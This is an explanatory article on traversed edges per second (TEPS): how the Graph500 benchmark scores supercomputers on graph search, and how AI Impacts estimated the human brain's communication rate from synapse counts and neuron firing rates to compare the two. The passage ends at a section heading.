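# Traversed edges per second as a metric for comparing brains with supercomputers

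## Why compare brains and computers by communication

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer can follow the links of a very large network. It is the score used in Graph500, a ranking of computers by graph-search speed that has come out twice a year since 2010. The use of TEPS to compare supercomputers with the human brain comes from *Brain performance in TEPS*, a web page by AI Impacts, a research project that studies how and when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive. The page was published on 6 May 2015 and last updated on 10 December 2020. It estimates how many signals pass between brain cells each second and compares that number with the scores of supercomputers.

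AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The fastest computer at the time, Sequoia in California, reached about 24 trillion, just above the bottom of that range. According to the chip maker NVIDIA, a cluster in Dallas reached 410 trillion in November 2025, within a factor of 1.6 of the top. The value of these figures depends on what is counted in brains and in computers, whether the two counts match, and what a match would show.

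### One small network, read two ways

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points, called vertices or nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. NVIDIA uses LinkedIn as an example, where each member's profile is a vertex and each connection between two members is an edge. The number of edges at a vertex is its degree. Degree varies widely on LinkedIn, since some members have five connections and others have 50,000.

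One example is a graph with five vertices, A to E, and five edges: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D and D–E. It can be drawn as a diamond with corners A, B, D and C, and with E attached to D.

A computer stores this drawing as a set of adjacency lists. A's list holds B and C, B's list holds A and D, C's list holds A and D, D's list holds B, C and E, and E's list holds D. SPEC's *854.graph500_s*, the documentation for a test program based on Graph500, treats efficient stepping through such lists as a good sign that a machine can handle other graph work.

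Suppose the vertices are people and the task is to find everyone connected to A, directly or indirectly. The computer reads A's list and finds B and C. It reads their lists and finds D, as well as A, which it can skip. It then reads D's list and finds E. This procedure is called a breadth-first search. It visits all the neighbours of the starting vertex, then all their unvisited neighbours, and so on. The search has now reached all five vertices, which are joined by five edges. If it took a millionth of a second, the computer ran at 5 million TEPS.

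The same five points can also represent brain cells called neurons, which signal to other cells with brief electrical pulses known as action potentials, or spikes. A spike travels from the body of the neuron along a thin fibre, the axon, to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it typically releases a chemical that acts on the next cell. The neurons are the vertices of the graph and the synapses are its edges. These edges have a direction, because a synapse of this kind carries signals only one way. In this example, A signals to B and C, B and C both signal to D, and D signals to E.

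Over one second, neuron A fires three times, B once, C twice, D once and E not at all. Each of A's spikes goes to two synapses, which makes six crossings. B adds one crossing, C adds two and D adds one, so the seven spikes produce ten crossings. Each crossing is a synapse-spike, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse, and AI Impacts counts it as the traversal of an edge. This patch of brain therefore runs at 10 TEPS. The whole brain has around 100 billion neurons, so AI Impacts had to use averages to do the same kind of calculation.

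AI Impacts argued that brains and computers can be measured in the same unit because both send messages along the edges of a graph, although a brain cannot run the Graph500 search. It also pointed out that a computer with a given score can hold many different graphs and pass signals through any of them, whereas nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly.

### Arithmetic and data movement

The usual measure of a supercomputer is floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in a format that can represent fractions and very large or very small values. The best-known ranking, the TOP500, orders supercomputers by the FLOPS they achieve on Linpack, a program that solves an enormous system of linear equations. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, kept first place in November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops,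 or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

A processor has to fetch two numbers before it can add them. They may be stored on the same chip, in memory a few centimetres away, or in another cabinet, and fetching them takes longer the farther away they are. FLOPS counts only the arithmetic. This hardly matters on Linpack, because the program uses each number many times after fetching it. A typical step, multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, takes about 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, or a thousand operations for each number fetched, so the processor spends most of its time calculating.

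In the graph search from A to E, by contrast, the computer did practically no arithmetic. It looked up lists and checked whether it had seen each name before. It also couldn't choose lists far in advance, because it had no reason to open D's list until B's or C's list had shown that D was there. The record run in Dallas used a graph with 35 trillion edges on just over 1,000 linked computers. At that size, the next list will often be on a different machine. Speed then depends on how fast the system can move small pieces of data between unpredictable places, and faster arithmetic barely helps.

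Graph500's promoters wanted a benchmark that would expose this weakness. AI Impacts quotes Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, who saw a "tremendous imbalance" between computers' ability to calculate and their ability to move data. It also quotes John Gustafson, then a director at Intel Labs, who thought vendors had made floating-point arithmetic so fast that its speed almost no longer predicted performance across the full range of applications. He hoped a new contest would push vendors to work on communication.

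The scores of actual machines support both fairly well, though both were arguing for a new ranking and so might naturally have overstated the case. The table takes its Linpack scores from *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), an overview of supercomputer rankings by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. Its graph-search scores come from the Graph500 list of June 2025 and are in billions of TEPS (GTEPS). The middle column shows the share of its theoretical peak arithmetic speed that each machine reached on HPCG, a test whose mix of work is closer to that of ordinary scientific programs.

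| Machine | Linpack (petaflops, 10^15 FLOPS) | Share of peak on HPCG | Graph search (GTEPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (United States) | 1,353 | 0.7% | 29,655 |
| Aurora (United States) | 1,012 | 0.3% | 69,373 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 3.0% | 204,068 |

A supercomputer that is faster at arithmetic can be slower at searching graphs. Frontier calculates about three times as fast as Fugaku, but Fugaku searches graphs nearly seven times as fast as Frontier. *Results of the World Rankings* (2025), from RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, reports that the machine ranked first on Graph500 for the eleventh consecutive time and seventh on the TOP500.

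Some of that gap is probably due to software. A Graph500 score depends on both the machine and the search program it runs, and Frontier ran a program derived from Fugaku's, which may not have suited Frontier's hardware. The Dallas cluster shows how much scores can change on similar equipment. Its run in June 2025 used 512 nodes (individual computers) and scored about 127 trillion TEPS. The record run a few months later used about twice as many nodes and scored more than three times as much, so something besides the quantity of hardware had probably improved. NVIDIA credits much of the record to messaging software that lets its graphics chips exchange data without going through the central processors.

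Some machines do well on both measures, so the table does not establish a general rule. LineShine, for example, led the TOP500 in June 2026 and came second on Graph500.

Fugaku's HPCG results agree with its graph scores. It reached 16.0 petaflops on HPCG, compared with Frontier's 14.1, despite having a third of Frontier's Linpack speed. A FLOPS figure alone is a poor guide to how well a computer moves data.

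### Two practical reasons for counting spikes

AI Impacts suspected that communication limits both brains and large computers more than computation does. It also had two practical reasons for measuring the brain by communication, which matter somewhat even if that suspicion is wrong.

One reason to compare brains and computers by communication is that spikes are easier to count than the brain's "operations". AI Impacts argued that spikes seem to account for most of the brain's long-distance communication, and that their information content is fairly easy to quantify. It is hard to say how many operations the brain performs because nobody knows in detail how it represents its computations.

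During the one second described above, neuron D in the small network received three spikes, one from B and two from C, and anyone with a good enough recording would get the same count. How much arithmetic D did depends on how the neuron is described. If a neuron simply adds up its inputs, three additions might be enough. If an accurate description has to track the voltage across D's membrane in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the count is 10,000 updates, each of several operations, whether or not any spikes arrive. Anyone making an estimate in FLOPS has to choose between these descriptions, and that choice can affect the result more than any measurement does.

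Counting spikes is still very imprecise. The top of AI Impacts' range is about 36 times the bottom, mostly because the average firing rate of neurons is so uncertain. The method is also simple partly because it ignores communication inside each neuron, and AI Impacts accepted that it might therefore underestimate the brain's total.

AI Impacts saw a related problem with measuring computers by arithmetic. Chips designed for one kind of calculation can do it much faster than general-purpose computers, so a forecast based on ordinary computers could give too late a date for human-level hardware. AI Impacts expected specialized hardware to speed up communication much less, but said it had not investigated this.

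A count of communication is also useful as a largely independent check on earlier estimates of the brain's computing performance. AI Impacts names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom as having made such estimates and drawn conclusions from them about the arrival of AI. It knew of no earlier estimate of the total communication within the brain. If the earlier estimates all rest on guesses about what counts as an operation, they may all be wrong in the same direction, and a figure that avoids those guesses could reveal the error.

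The check is indirect because no fixed rate converts TEPS into FLOPS. The estimates can instead be compared by the hardware each implies, and by the price of that hardware or the date it becomes available. They are also not fully independent. Moravec scaled up from the computing needed to match the retina, which has little in common with a count of spikes. Kurzweil, however, multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and by a rate of calculation per connection. Estimates like his depend on the number of connections, as the TEPS figure does, so an error in that number would push both results in the same direction.

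## What a Graph500 score counts

Graph500 grew out of what Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories called "an exciting dinner conversation" at a supercomputing conference in 2009. In Sandia's *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (2010), he complained that the Linpack benchmark "doesn't measure performance for the applications we need". Those applications were searches through huge collections of linked records, such as a company's 15 billion daily log entries or the files of 50 million patients. Sandia's examples also included the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 25 billion neurons and about 7,000 connections each, or 175 trillion in all. The founders thought of the cortex as data for a computer to search, not as a machine to compare with one.

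A committee of more than 30 people, some of them from chip makers such as Intel and NVIDIA, presented the benchmark in early June 2010. The first list followed on 17 November, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. The facility's machine, Intrepid, ranked first of nine entries with 6.6 billion TEPS.

The results in Sandia National Laboratories' *Tougher rating system evaluates nine supercomputer capabilities* (2010) show that the organisers ranked those nine machines by graph size first and speed second. Jaguar, at Oak Ridge, came eighth with 800 million TEPS, two places below a machine that ran at a sixteenth of its speed but had searched a graph four times as large. Murphy said that the owners of some machines with high Linpack rankings had tried the test but had not released their results. A year later the list had 50 entries.

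### The test, step by step

*Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010, last revised in 2017) sets out the rules. They specify the kind of graph and the form of the answer but leave the search method open.

First, a program generates the graph. The entrant chooses one number, the scale, which is the base-two logarithm of the number of vertices. The number of edges is always 16 times the number of vertices. Since each edge has two ends, a vertex has 32 edges on average. The graph in the Dallas record had a scale of 41, or about 2.2 trillion vertices.

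The program uses a Kronecker generator, which spreads edges very unevenly among the vertices. The generator works as if on a square table with a row and a column for every vertex, where a mark in a cell means that an edge joins the row's vertex to the column's. To place an edge, the program cuts the table into quarters and picks one at random, with a 57% chance of the top left, 19% each for the top right and bottom left, and 5% for the bottom right. It repeats this within the chosen quarter until a single cell is left.

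With eight vertices this takes three rounds. An edge has a 76% chance of landing in the upper half each time, so its chance of ending up in the top row is 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76, or 44%. For the bottom row, the chance is 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24, or 1.4%. The first vertex therefore starts about 32 times as many edges as the last, and every further round widens the gap. At scale 41 these probabilities give the best-connected vertex around 900 million links, counting repeats, and leave roughly seven in ten vertices with none. Nakao, Ueno and colleagues (2021) point out in *Performance of the Supercomputer Fugaku for Breadth-First Search in Graph500 Benchmark* that social networks are lopsided in a similar way.

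The generator gives the lowest numbers to the vertices with the most edges. A computer could exploit this by storing those vertices side by side, so the program renumbers all the vertices at random and shuffles the list of edges.

Next, the computer turns the shuffled list into a data structure that suits its search, such as the adjacency lists described earlier. Graph500 reports the time for this step separately, and it doesn't affect the score. On the June 2025 list, Fugaku took 6,788 seconds, nearly two hours, to build a structure it could search in 0.69 seconds. A machine in Wuhan took four and a half hours, while the Dallas cluster needed only 43 seconds. Entrants can use this step to undo some of the shuffling. Nakao and colleagues, who wrote Fugaku's search program, renumber the vertices in each part of the graph by degree, so that the entries the computer reads most often sit close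 together in memory.

The benchmark then picks 64 starting vertices at random from those with at least one link, and the computer runs a breadth-first search from each. It has to run the searches one at a time and may not carry information from one to the next. The clock starts just before the computer visits the starting vertex and stops when the answer is in memory. The answer lists each vertex's parent, which is the neighbour from which the search reached it.

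After each search, a separate and untimed program checks the answer:

- The parents form a tree, with no loops.
- Each parent is exactly one step closer to the start than its child.
- No edge in the original list joins vertices whose distances from the start differ by more than one step.
- The tree covers everything connected to the start.
- Every link between a child and its parent is a real edge of the graph.

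The score for one search is

TEPS = m / t

where t is the time in seconds and m is the "number of undirected edges in a traversed component of the graph". A component is a set of vertices that are all connected to one another, directly or indirectly, so m covers the edges among the vertices that the search reached. Bader and colleagues define it as the number of self-loops (edges from a vertex to itself) in the component plus half the number of other entries. The halving is there because an ordinary edge has an entry at each of its two ends.

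The Graph500 sample program counts m from the original list of edges. The generator creates some self-loops and repeated edges, and the rules let the computer discard both before it searches. So even in the simplest case, m can include edges that were discarded before the search began.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the 64 results. Suppose a computer covers 100 edges in one second on one search and 100 edges in four seconds on another. Its two rates are 100 and 25 TEPS, and their ordinary average is 62.5. But the computer covered 200 edges in five seconds, or 40 TEPS, which is the harmonic mean. Fixstars, a software company that helped to write Fugaku's search program, reports in *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500* (2025) that Fugaku covered 140.7 trillion edges per search in an average of 0.69 seconds, which gives its 2025 score of 204 trillion TEPS.

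### A search by hand

An example graph has eight vertices, A to H, and 12 edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, B–E, B–F, C–G, C–H, D–E, E–F, F–G and G–H. The search starts at A.

A's list holds B and C, so the computer records A as the parent of both. It then reads B's list, where A and C are old and D, E and F are new, and C's list, where G and H are new. Now all eight vertices have parents except A, the start. The computer still reads the lists of D, E, F, G and H, because they could contain new vertices, but it finds none.

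Each of the 12 edges appears in two lists, so the computer has checked 24 entries. If each check takes a tenth of a microsecond, the search takes 2.4 microseconds. The score is 12 edges divided by 2.4 microseconds, or 5 million TEPS. Adding two vertices joined only to each other would not change the score, because a search from A would never reach them.

The validation step would catch a wrong answer. Suppose the program had recorded G as the parent of H. H would then be three steps from A, while C is one step away, so the edge C–H would join vertices whose distances from A differ by two. Validation has to check every edge in the list to detect this, but the search can examine far fewer.

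### Edges that count although nobody inspects them

More than half of the 24 checks came after the computer had already reached every vertex. Searches of Graph500's graphs also waste many checks, because they reach most of the vertices within two or three steps and then keep checking edges that lead back to them. In 2012 Scott Beamer, Krste Asanović and David Patterson published direction-optimizing breadth-first search to reduce this waste, and many Graph500 entrants have since adopted it.

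The search begins in the usual way, working outward from the starting vertex. Once the latest batch of vertices is large, the computer reverses direction. It goes through the vertices it has not reached yet and reads each one's list of neighbors until it finds a member of the latest batch. That member becomes the vertex's parent, and the computer skips the rest of the list.

In the graph of eight vertices, the computer first reads A's list and finds B and C, as before. It then reads D's list, which begins with B. B is in the latest batch, so the computer assigns D a parent after one check. It also finds B at once for E and F, and C for G and H.

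| Vertex | Adjacency list | Entries checked in the ordinary search | Entries checked in the direction-optimizing search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 2 |
| B | A, C, D, E, F | 5 | 0 |
| C | A, B, G, H | 4 | 0 |
| D | B, E | 2 | 1 |
| E | B, D, F | 3 | 1 |
| F | B, E, G | 3 | 1 |
| G | C, F, H | 3 | 1 |
| H | C, G | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 7 |

Seven checks take 0.7 microseconds, but m is still 12, so the score rises from 5 million to 17 million TEPS. Five edges (B–C, D–E, E–F, F–G and G–H) count as traversed even though the computer never looked at them. The lists happen to be in a favorable order here, but even in the worst order the computer would need only 15 checks, still well below 24.

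On large graphs the saving can be much bigger. Kogge (2016), in *The BFS Kernel*, lecture slides by a member of Graph500's executive committee, puts the best case at a tenfold reduction in the edges the computer follows. Green (2021), in *ButterFly BFS*, likewise writes that a search can avoid 90% of them. Both figures describe what the method can achieve, not the average over actual entries. The gain in speed is somewhat smaller. Kogge reproduces measurements by Beamer and colleagues in which the method made searches three to eight times as fast, depending on the graph.

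Green, who works at NVIDIA, calls the TEPS metric "not accurate" because it includes edges that the search skips. This criticism is fair if the score is supposed to count only the edges followed. A search that skips 90% of the edges and scores 410 trillion TEPS inspects about 41 trillion edges a second.

But the rule makes sense for ranking computers. In the example, both searches ran at 10 million checks a second. A metric based on checks would have given them the same score, although one finished in less than a third of the time, and programmers could have raised their scores by adding pointless work. Kogge describes TEPS as a property of the graph rather than the algorithm, so an edge counts once whether the computer crosses it twice or never. In effect, the score measures how fast a computer completes a search, expressed in edges per second.

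The saving also depends on the type of graph and the problem. Green notes that the method helps less on networks where the search needs many steps, because the latest batch stays small for most of the search. The method also doesn't suit the second benchmark that the Graph500 committee announced in June 2012, in which each edge has a length and the computer has to find the shortest route from the start to every other vertex. Murphy compared the task to finding the fewest people between two members of LinkedIn, in *Graph500 adds new measurement of supercomputing performance* (2012). When lengths differ, the first parent the computer finds may not be on the shortest route, so it can't stop there. Graph500 has published a separate list for this benchmark since November 2017.

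Green's own program searches only outward, without the shortcut, and still exceeded 300 billion TEPS on a single server with 16 graphics chips. Its graph had half the usual number of edges per vertex, so the result isn't directly comparable with those on the list.

Programmers have found other ways to reduce the work of a search. NTT (2024), the Japanese telecoms company, developed an algorithm called Forest Pruning that helped to raise Fugaku's record by about 20%. Fixstars mentions a preparatory step that removes unnecessary vertices without changing the result. A vertex can be unnecessary if it has only one neighbour. Unless the search starts at that vertex, the neighbour is its only possible parent, so a program can fill in the answer without searching.

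Fugaku's score rose from 103 trillion TEPS in November 2020 to 204 trillion in June 2025, on slightly fewer nodes. Part of the gain came from a program that used less memory, which made room for a larger graph. Larger searches are easier to divide efficiently among many processors. The team also tried different seeds, the numbers that start the random generator, and looked for ones that gave good results. Fixstars presents this as a way to reduce random variation, but it also means that the score comes from a favourable seed rather than a typical one.

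### Which parts of the machine set the speed

Measurements on Fugaku confirm that arithmetic hardly affects the score. Each processor has two sets of circuits for floating-point arithmetic, and Nakao and colleagues switched one of them off. The score didn't change, and the edges traversed per unit of energy rose by roughly 30%. When they raised the processor's clock speed by 10%, the score rose by only 4 to 7%.

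Memory matters much more, especially its speed for small, scattered requests. A search program can use a single bit to mark whether each vertex has been reached. On Blue Gene/Q, the IBM design behind Sequoia, a node with 16.8 million vertices needs about 2 megabytes for these bits. They fit easily in the processor's cache, a small store of fast memory on the chip, so the computer can check whether a vertex has been reached without using main memory.

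Kogge's figures for Blue Gene/Q show how much performance depends on keeping data in fast memory. The fastest runs reached 0.375 GTEPS per node, with 16.8 million vertices on each node. A 2015 run with 64 times as many vertices per node reached 0.0094 GTEPS per node, about one-fortieth as much. Its nodes had only 16 bytes of memory per vertex, while the full graph takes up about 280, so they presumably had to keep most of the graph in slower storage.

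Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a memory can deliver per second, is less clearly the limit. Kogge found a strong correlation between bandwidth and score across the Graph500 list. In a later dissertation on graph processing, Beamer found that the systems studied there were rarely short of bandwidth. These findings can both be right, because larger machines tend to have more of every resource, so a correlation across the list doesn't identify which part limits a search. A processor that spends its time waiting for one small item after another can also leave much of its bandwidth unused.

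When a graph is too large for one machine, the network becomes the main difficulty. Green writes that performance can fall up to tenfold when a search moves from one node to several. Kogge found that for the sparsest problems, clusters needed 10 to 1,000 nodes to match the best machines with a single shared memory.

Nakao and colleagues ran their search on a sixteenth of Fugaku, a quarter of it, and the whole machine, enlarging the graph in proportion.

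| Nodes | Scale | GTEPS | Share of time on local calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,936 | 37 | 13,738 | 39.8% |
| 39,744 | 39 | 38,749 | 33.6% |
| 158,976 | 41 | 102,956 | 25.6% |

Sixteen times as many nodes produced only 7.5 times the score. On the whole machine, nodes spent about three quarters of their time exchanging data or waiting for one another.

A comparison with Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, suggests the same. A Fugaku node has 26 times the peak arithmetic speed of a K node and 16 times the memory bandwidth, but it can send data into the network only twice as fast. Its score is also about twice as high, at 770 million TEPS against 377 million. Nakao and colleagues don't attribute this to the network alone, because their program also used memory inefficiently within each Fugaku processor.

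Much of the skill in writing a search program therefore lies in sending fewer, larger messages. Suppose one node holds the lists of A to D and another holds those of E to H. The first node reads B's list and finds E. It could request E's record from the second node, wait for the reply, then send back a change. Or it could send a single message instructing the second node to record B as E's parent if E is new, and continue without waiting. Programmers call this an active message because it makes the receiving node do the work where the data already is.

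Such a message is much smaller than the packet that carries it. According to Kogge, a pair of vertices on Blue Gene/Q takes up at most 6 bytes, but every network packet has 40 bytes of header and trailer plus a payload in multiples of 32 bytes. A pair sent alone therefore takes up 72 bytes. If the node waits until it has 40 pairs for the same destination and sends them together, each pair takes up about 7 bytes. This aggregation works well in the middle of a search, when there are huge numbers of edges to report, and less well in the first and last steps, when packets are sent nearly empty.

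The messaging software behind NVIDIA's record in Dallas does all this on graphics chips. Active messages were originally designed for central processors, where hundreds of threads (separate streams of instructions) can send messages at once. NVIDIA rebuilt the system so that hundreds of thousands of threads on graphics chips can send messages, which the chips also combine. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has reason to credit them for the record, but its account fits the measurements from Fugaku, where communication and waiting took up most of the time.

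### One computer, a small graph and a high rank

If the network is the main obstacle, the easiest way to get a high score is to use a single computer. The list now ranks machines by speed alone, regardless of graph size. In June 2025, it ranked two single computers just above two large clusters. The search times below are calculated from the scale and the score.

| Rank | Machine | Nodes | Scale | Edges in the graph | GTEPS | Time per search |
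|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Tianhe-HNU | 1 | 26 | 1.1 billion | 1,845 | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 21 | RAZIEL | 1 | 28 | 4.3 billion | 1,679 | 2.6 milliseconds |
| 22 | MeluXina | 384 | 36 | 1.1 trillion | 1,527 | 0.7 seconds |
| 23 | Nurion | 1,024 | 37 | 2.2 trillion | 1,456 | 1.5 seconds |

Nurion searched a graph about 2,000 times as large as Tianhe-HNU's but ranked three places lower. Under the 2010 rule, it would have been far ahead. Bader and colleagues still list solving the largest possible problem as a more important goal than finishing in the shortest time, but the ranking no longer reflects that order. They call the smallest class in their rules, scale 26, "toy". A graph of that size takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a good desktop computer.

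Tianhe-HNU's score also shows how far TEPS can be from the number of edges inspected. The machine has 64 processor cores, so each core is credited with about 29 billion edges a second. Ordinary cores run at two to four billion cycles a second, so each would have had to inspect seven or more edges in every cycle. That is very unlikely, and the cores much more likely skipped nearly all of the edges.

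A less specialised program scores far lower. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for its Grace processors includes a sample run of the standard Graph500 program at scale 28, the size RAZIEL used. The fastest search took 1.46 seconds, a rate of about 3 GTEPS. RAZIEL's score is more than 500 times as high. The hardware differs, but software must account for much of a gap that large.

These small entries dominate the energy ranking, which Graph500 has published since June 2013. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks Tianhe-HNU first for small graphs, at 22,302 million TEPS per watt. Fugaku reached 6.88 million per watt on its full-scale run in 2020. A separate table for larger graphs starts at scale 30, which single computers can also handle, and they hold its first 21 places. Nakao and colleagues concluded that the energy rules don't suit a machine of Fugaku's size.

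## How the brain's figure is calculated

AI Impacts estimated the brain's speed by multiplying the number of synapses by the number of spikes an average neuron fires per second. Since each spike normally reaches all of a neuron's outgoing synapses, the product approximates the number of synapse-spikes per second.

AI Impacts used a count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. It doesn't state the firing rates alongside the calculation, but dividing its results by these counts gives 0.1 and 2 spikes per second. *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015), also by AI Impacts, gives the same two figures as its best guess.

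- Low end: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS
- High end: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The rates differ by a factor of 20 and the synapse counts by a factor of 1.8.

### From slivers of tissue to a whole brain

Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. Carlsmith (2020) points out in a note to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, that synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so only an electron microscope shows them, and that they start to decay soon after death. Researchers instead count a tiny sample and scale up.

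*Ultrastructural sublaminar-specific diversity of excitatory synaptic boutons in layer 1*, a study of tissue from four patients, describes the disector method, the usual way of counting synapses. The researcher compares two neighbouring slices and counts only the synapses that appear in the first but not the second. A large synapse runs through more slices than a small one, but it ends only once, so size doesn't affect the count. Dividing the count by the volume between the slices gives the synapse density.

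Suppose the researcher examines 100 frames, each 5 by 5 micrometres, on pairs of slices 0.06 micrometres apart. Together the frames sample 150 cubic micrometres of tissue. If 60 synapses end there, the density is 0.4 per cubic micrometre, or 400 million per cubic millimetre. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has a volume of roughly 475,000 cubic millimetres, so it would contain 190 trillion synapses, or about 3 trillion for each one counted.

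The volume matters as much as the density. *Total Number Is Important*, a review of the method, cites studies that reported a normal density of neurons in one brain region of people with schizophrenia. A later study that also measured the region's volume found 40% fewer neurons in total.

In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) used this method on the brains of five young men. They sampled all four main regions of the neocortex and found an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17%. Decay after death probably didn't distort the result much. In a test on a dog, a cow and three pigs, a two-day delay before preserving the tissue lowered synapse density by 3.9%, which was not statistically significant.

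AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) uses a figure of 140 trillion synapses, taken from an article that gives the neocortex 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, a BioNumbers database entry, traces those figures to *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003), which puts the total slightly higher, at about 150 trillion. The 7,000 appears to be a rounded average, calculated by dividing a total by a number of neurons. More recent counts find fewer neurons, 12 to 16 billion according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If the density of synapses is right, a lower neuron count means that each neuron has more synapses, so multiplying the newer counts by 7,000 would underestimate the total.

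AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it scaled up from the neocortex in two ways. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume. If synapses are spread evenly by volume, the whole brain has 1/0.8, or about 1.3, times as many as the neocortex. The neocortex also uses about 44% of the brain's energy, so if synapses are distributed in proportion to energy use, the factor is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. Multiplying the neocortex's 140 trillion synapses by these factors gives a range of 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain. This range reflects uncertainty about the rest of the brain but not about the neocortex count.

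Newer electron microscopy gives somewhat higher counts. Some microscopes use an ion beam to shave the tissue and photograph each fresh surface, which lets researchers reconstruct every synapse in a small block. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 12,974 synapses in 63 blocks of human entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. In three of the layers, the density is 0.46 to 0.52 synapses per cubic micrometre. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* gives 0.33 to 0.47 for a single layer in three people whose brains contained the small deposits named in the title. If the whole neocortex had these densities, it would contain 157 to 247 trillion synapses. AI Impacts' two factors would then give the whole brain about 200 to 570 trillion.

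All 63 blocks together would fill only about 0.00003 cubic millimetres. The entorhinal study also avoided cell bodies and blood vessels, which take up space but contain few or no synapses, so scaling up from it overestimates the total.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used a higher density still, 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre. That gives 333 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone, more than AI Impacts' upper figure for the entire brain. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million per cubic millimetre. Lennie treated the density as the same in all species, but *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts it at about a billion per cubic millimetre in mice, roughly twice what the recent human samples show. The recent human counts are a better guide than Lennie's assumption, though they come from only a few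 places in the cortex.

### Firing rates from the brain's energy supply

Spikes cost energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Lennie used this to calculate how often neurons in the human neocortex can fire on average:

1. Brain scans show that the cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, the fuel that powers most processes in a cell. A neocortex of 475 grams therefore uses 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute.
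2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, drives the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes. Researchers know this share from experiments in which they blocked the pumps with a drug.
3. Cells need 1.3 × 10^21 of that to maintain their voltage at rest. This leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
4. Pumping the ions back after one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules. The neocortex can therefore afford about 3 billion spikes a second, or 0.16 for each of its 19 billion neurons.

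About half the energy used by a spike goes to the voltage changes it sets off in the receiving neurons, and a third goes to sending it along the axon. Lennie scaled up David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's estimate for rats by a factor of 3.3, because human neurons have longer branches and more synapses. But human neurons don't have correspondingly more energy to use. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Human neurons could therefore plausibly fire at an average rate well below that of rat neurons.

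Lennie elsewhere estimates that a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, which is more than the figure in this calculation. The two figures are consistent, because the larger one includes the energy for releasing and recycling the chemical transmitter, about 9% of the total, while the energy left over in step 3 covers only the pumps. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) checks this calculation and treats the difference as a small error.

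The subtraction in step 3 is a more serious weakness because it takes one large, uncertain number from another, so a modest error in either greatly changes the result. Published values for the pumps' share of energy run from 40% to 60%. At 60%, the firing rate rises to 0.30 per second, but at 40% it falls to 0.02, an eighth of Lennie's estimate. The 0.02 figure, which comes from the paper's own supplement, is hard to reconcile with Lennie's statement that no single source of uncertainty would have a large effect.

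Errors that make the estimate too low seem to have tighter limits. The highest published value for glucose use would raise the rate to 0.51 spikes per second. When Lennie set several inputs at once to values that favour more firing, the result was 0.94. At an average of 1.8, the neocortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Under the favourable assumptions, it would reach that point at 3.1.

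Later work has lowered the estimate of how much energy a spike uses. The estimate for rats assumed that four times the theoretical minimum of sodium enters the cell. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review, cites measurements showing only 25% more than the minimum. Using this figure in Lennie's budget cuts the energy per spike by a little over a quarter and raises the firing rate from 0.16 to about 0.22. The review adds that earlier budgets may have underestimated the energy used to recycle material at synapses. Correcting for that would lower the rate somewhat.

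AI Impacts extended Lennie's rate to the whole brain by assuming that a region's energy use is proportional to its volume times its firing rate. If the neocortex has 80% of the volume but uses 44% of the energy, the brain as a whole must fire faster than the neocortex does:

0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44 = 0.29 spikes per second

AI Impacts' high estimate for the neocortex is 1 spike per second. From this, the same formula gives 1.82, roughly the upper limit of 2.

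The two percentages are based on different volumes for the neocortex. Lennie derived the 44% from a neocortex of 475 cubic centimetres, about 37% of the brain. The 80% comes from a measurement of about 1,007 cubic centimetres, which probably includes the white matter (bundles of long axons) underneath. Replacing 80% with 37% lowers the formula's results from 0.29 to 0.13 and from 1.82 to 0.84. AI Impacts called the calculation very rough and had little confidence in it, but the correction more than halves the figure it mainly relied on for the top of the range.

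### Why electrodes give higher rates

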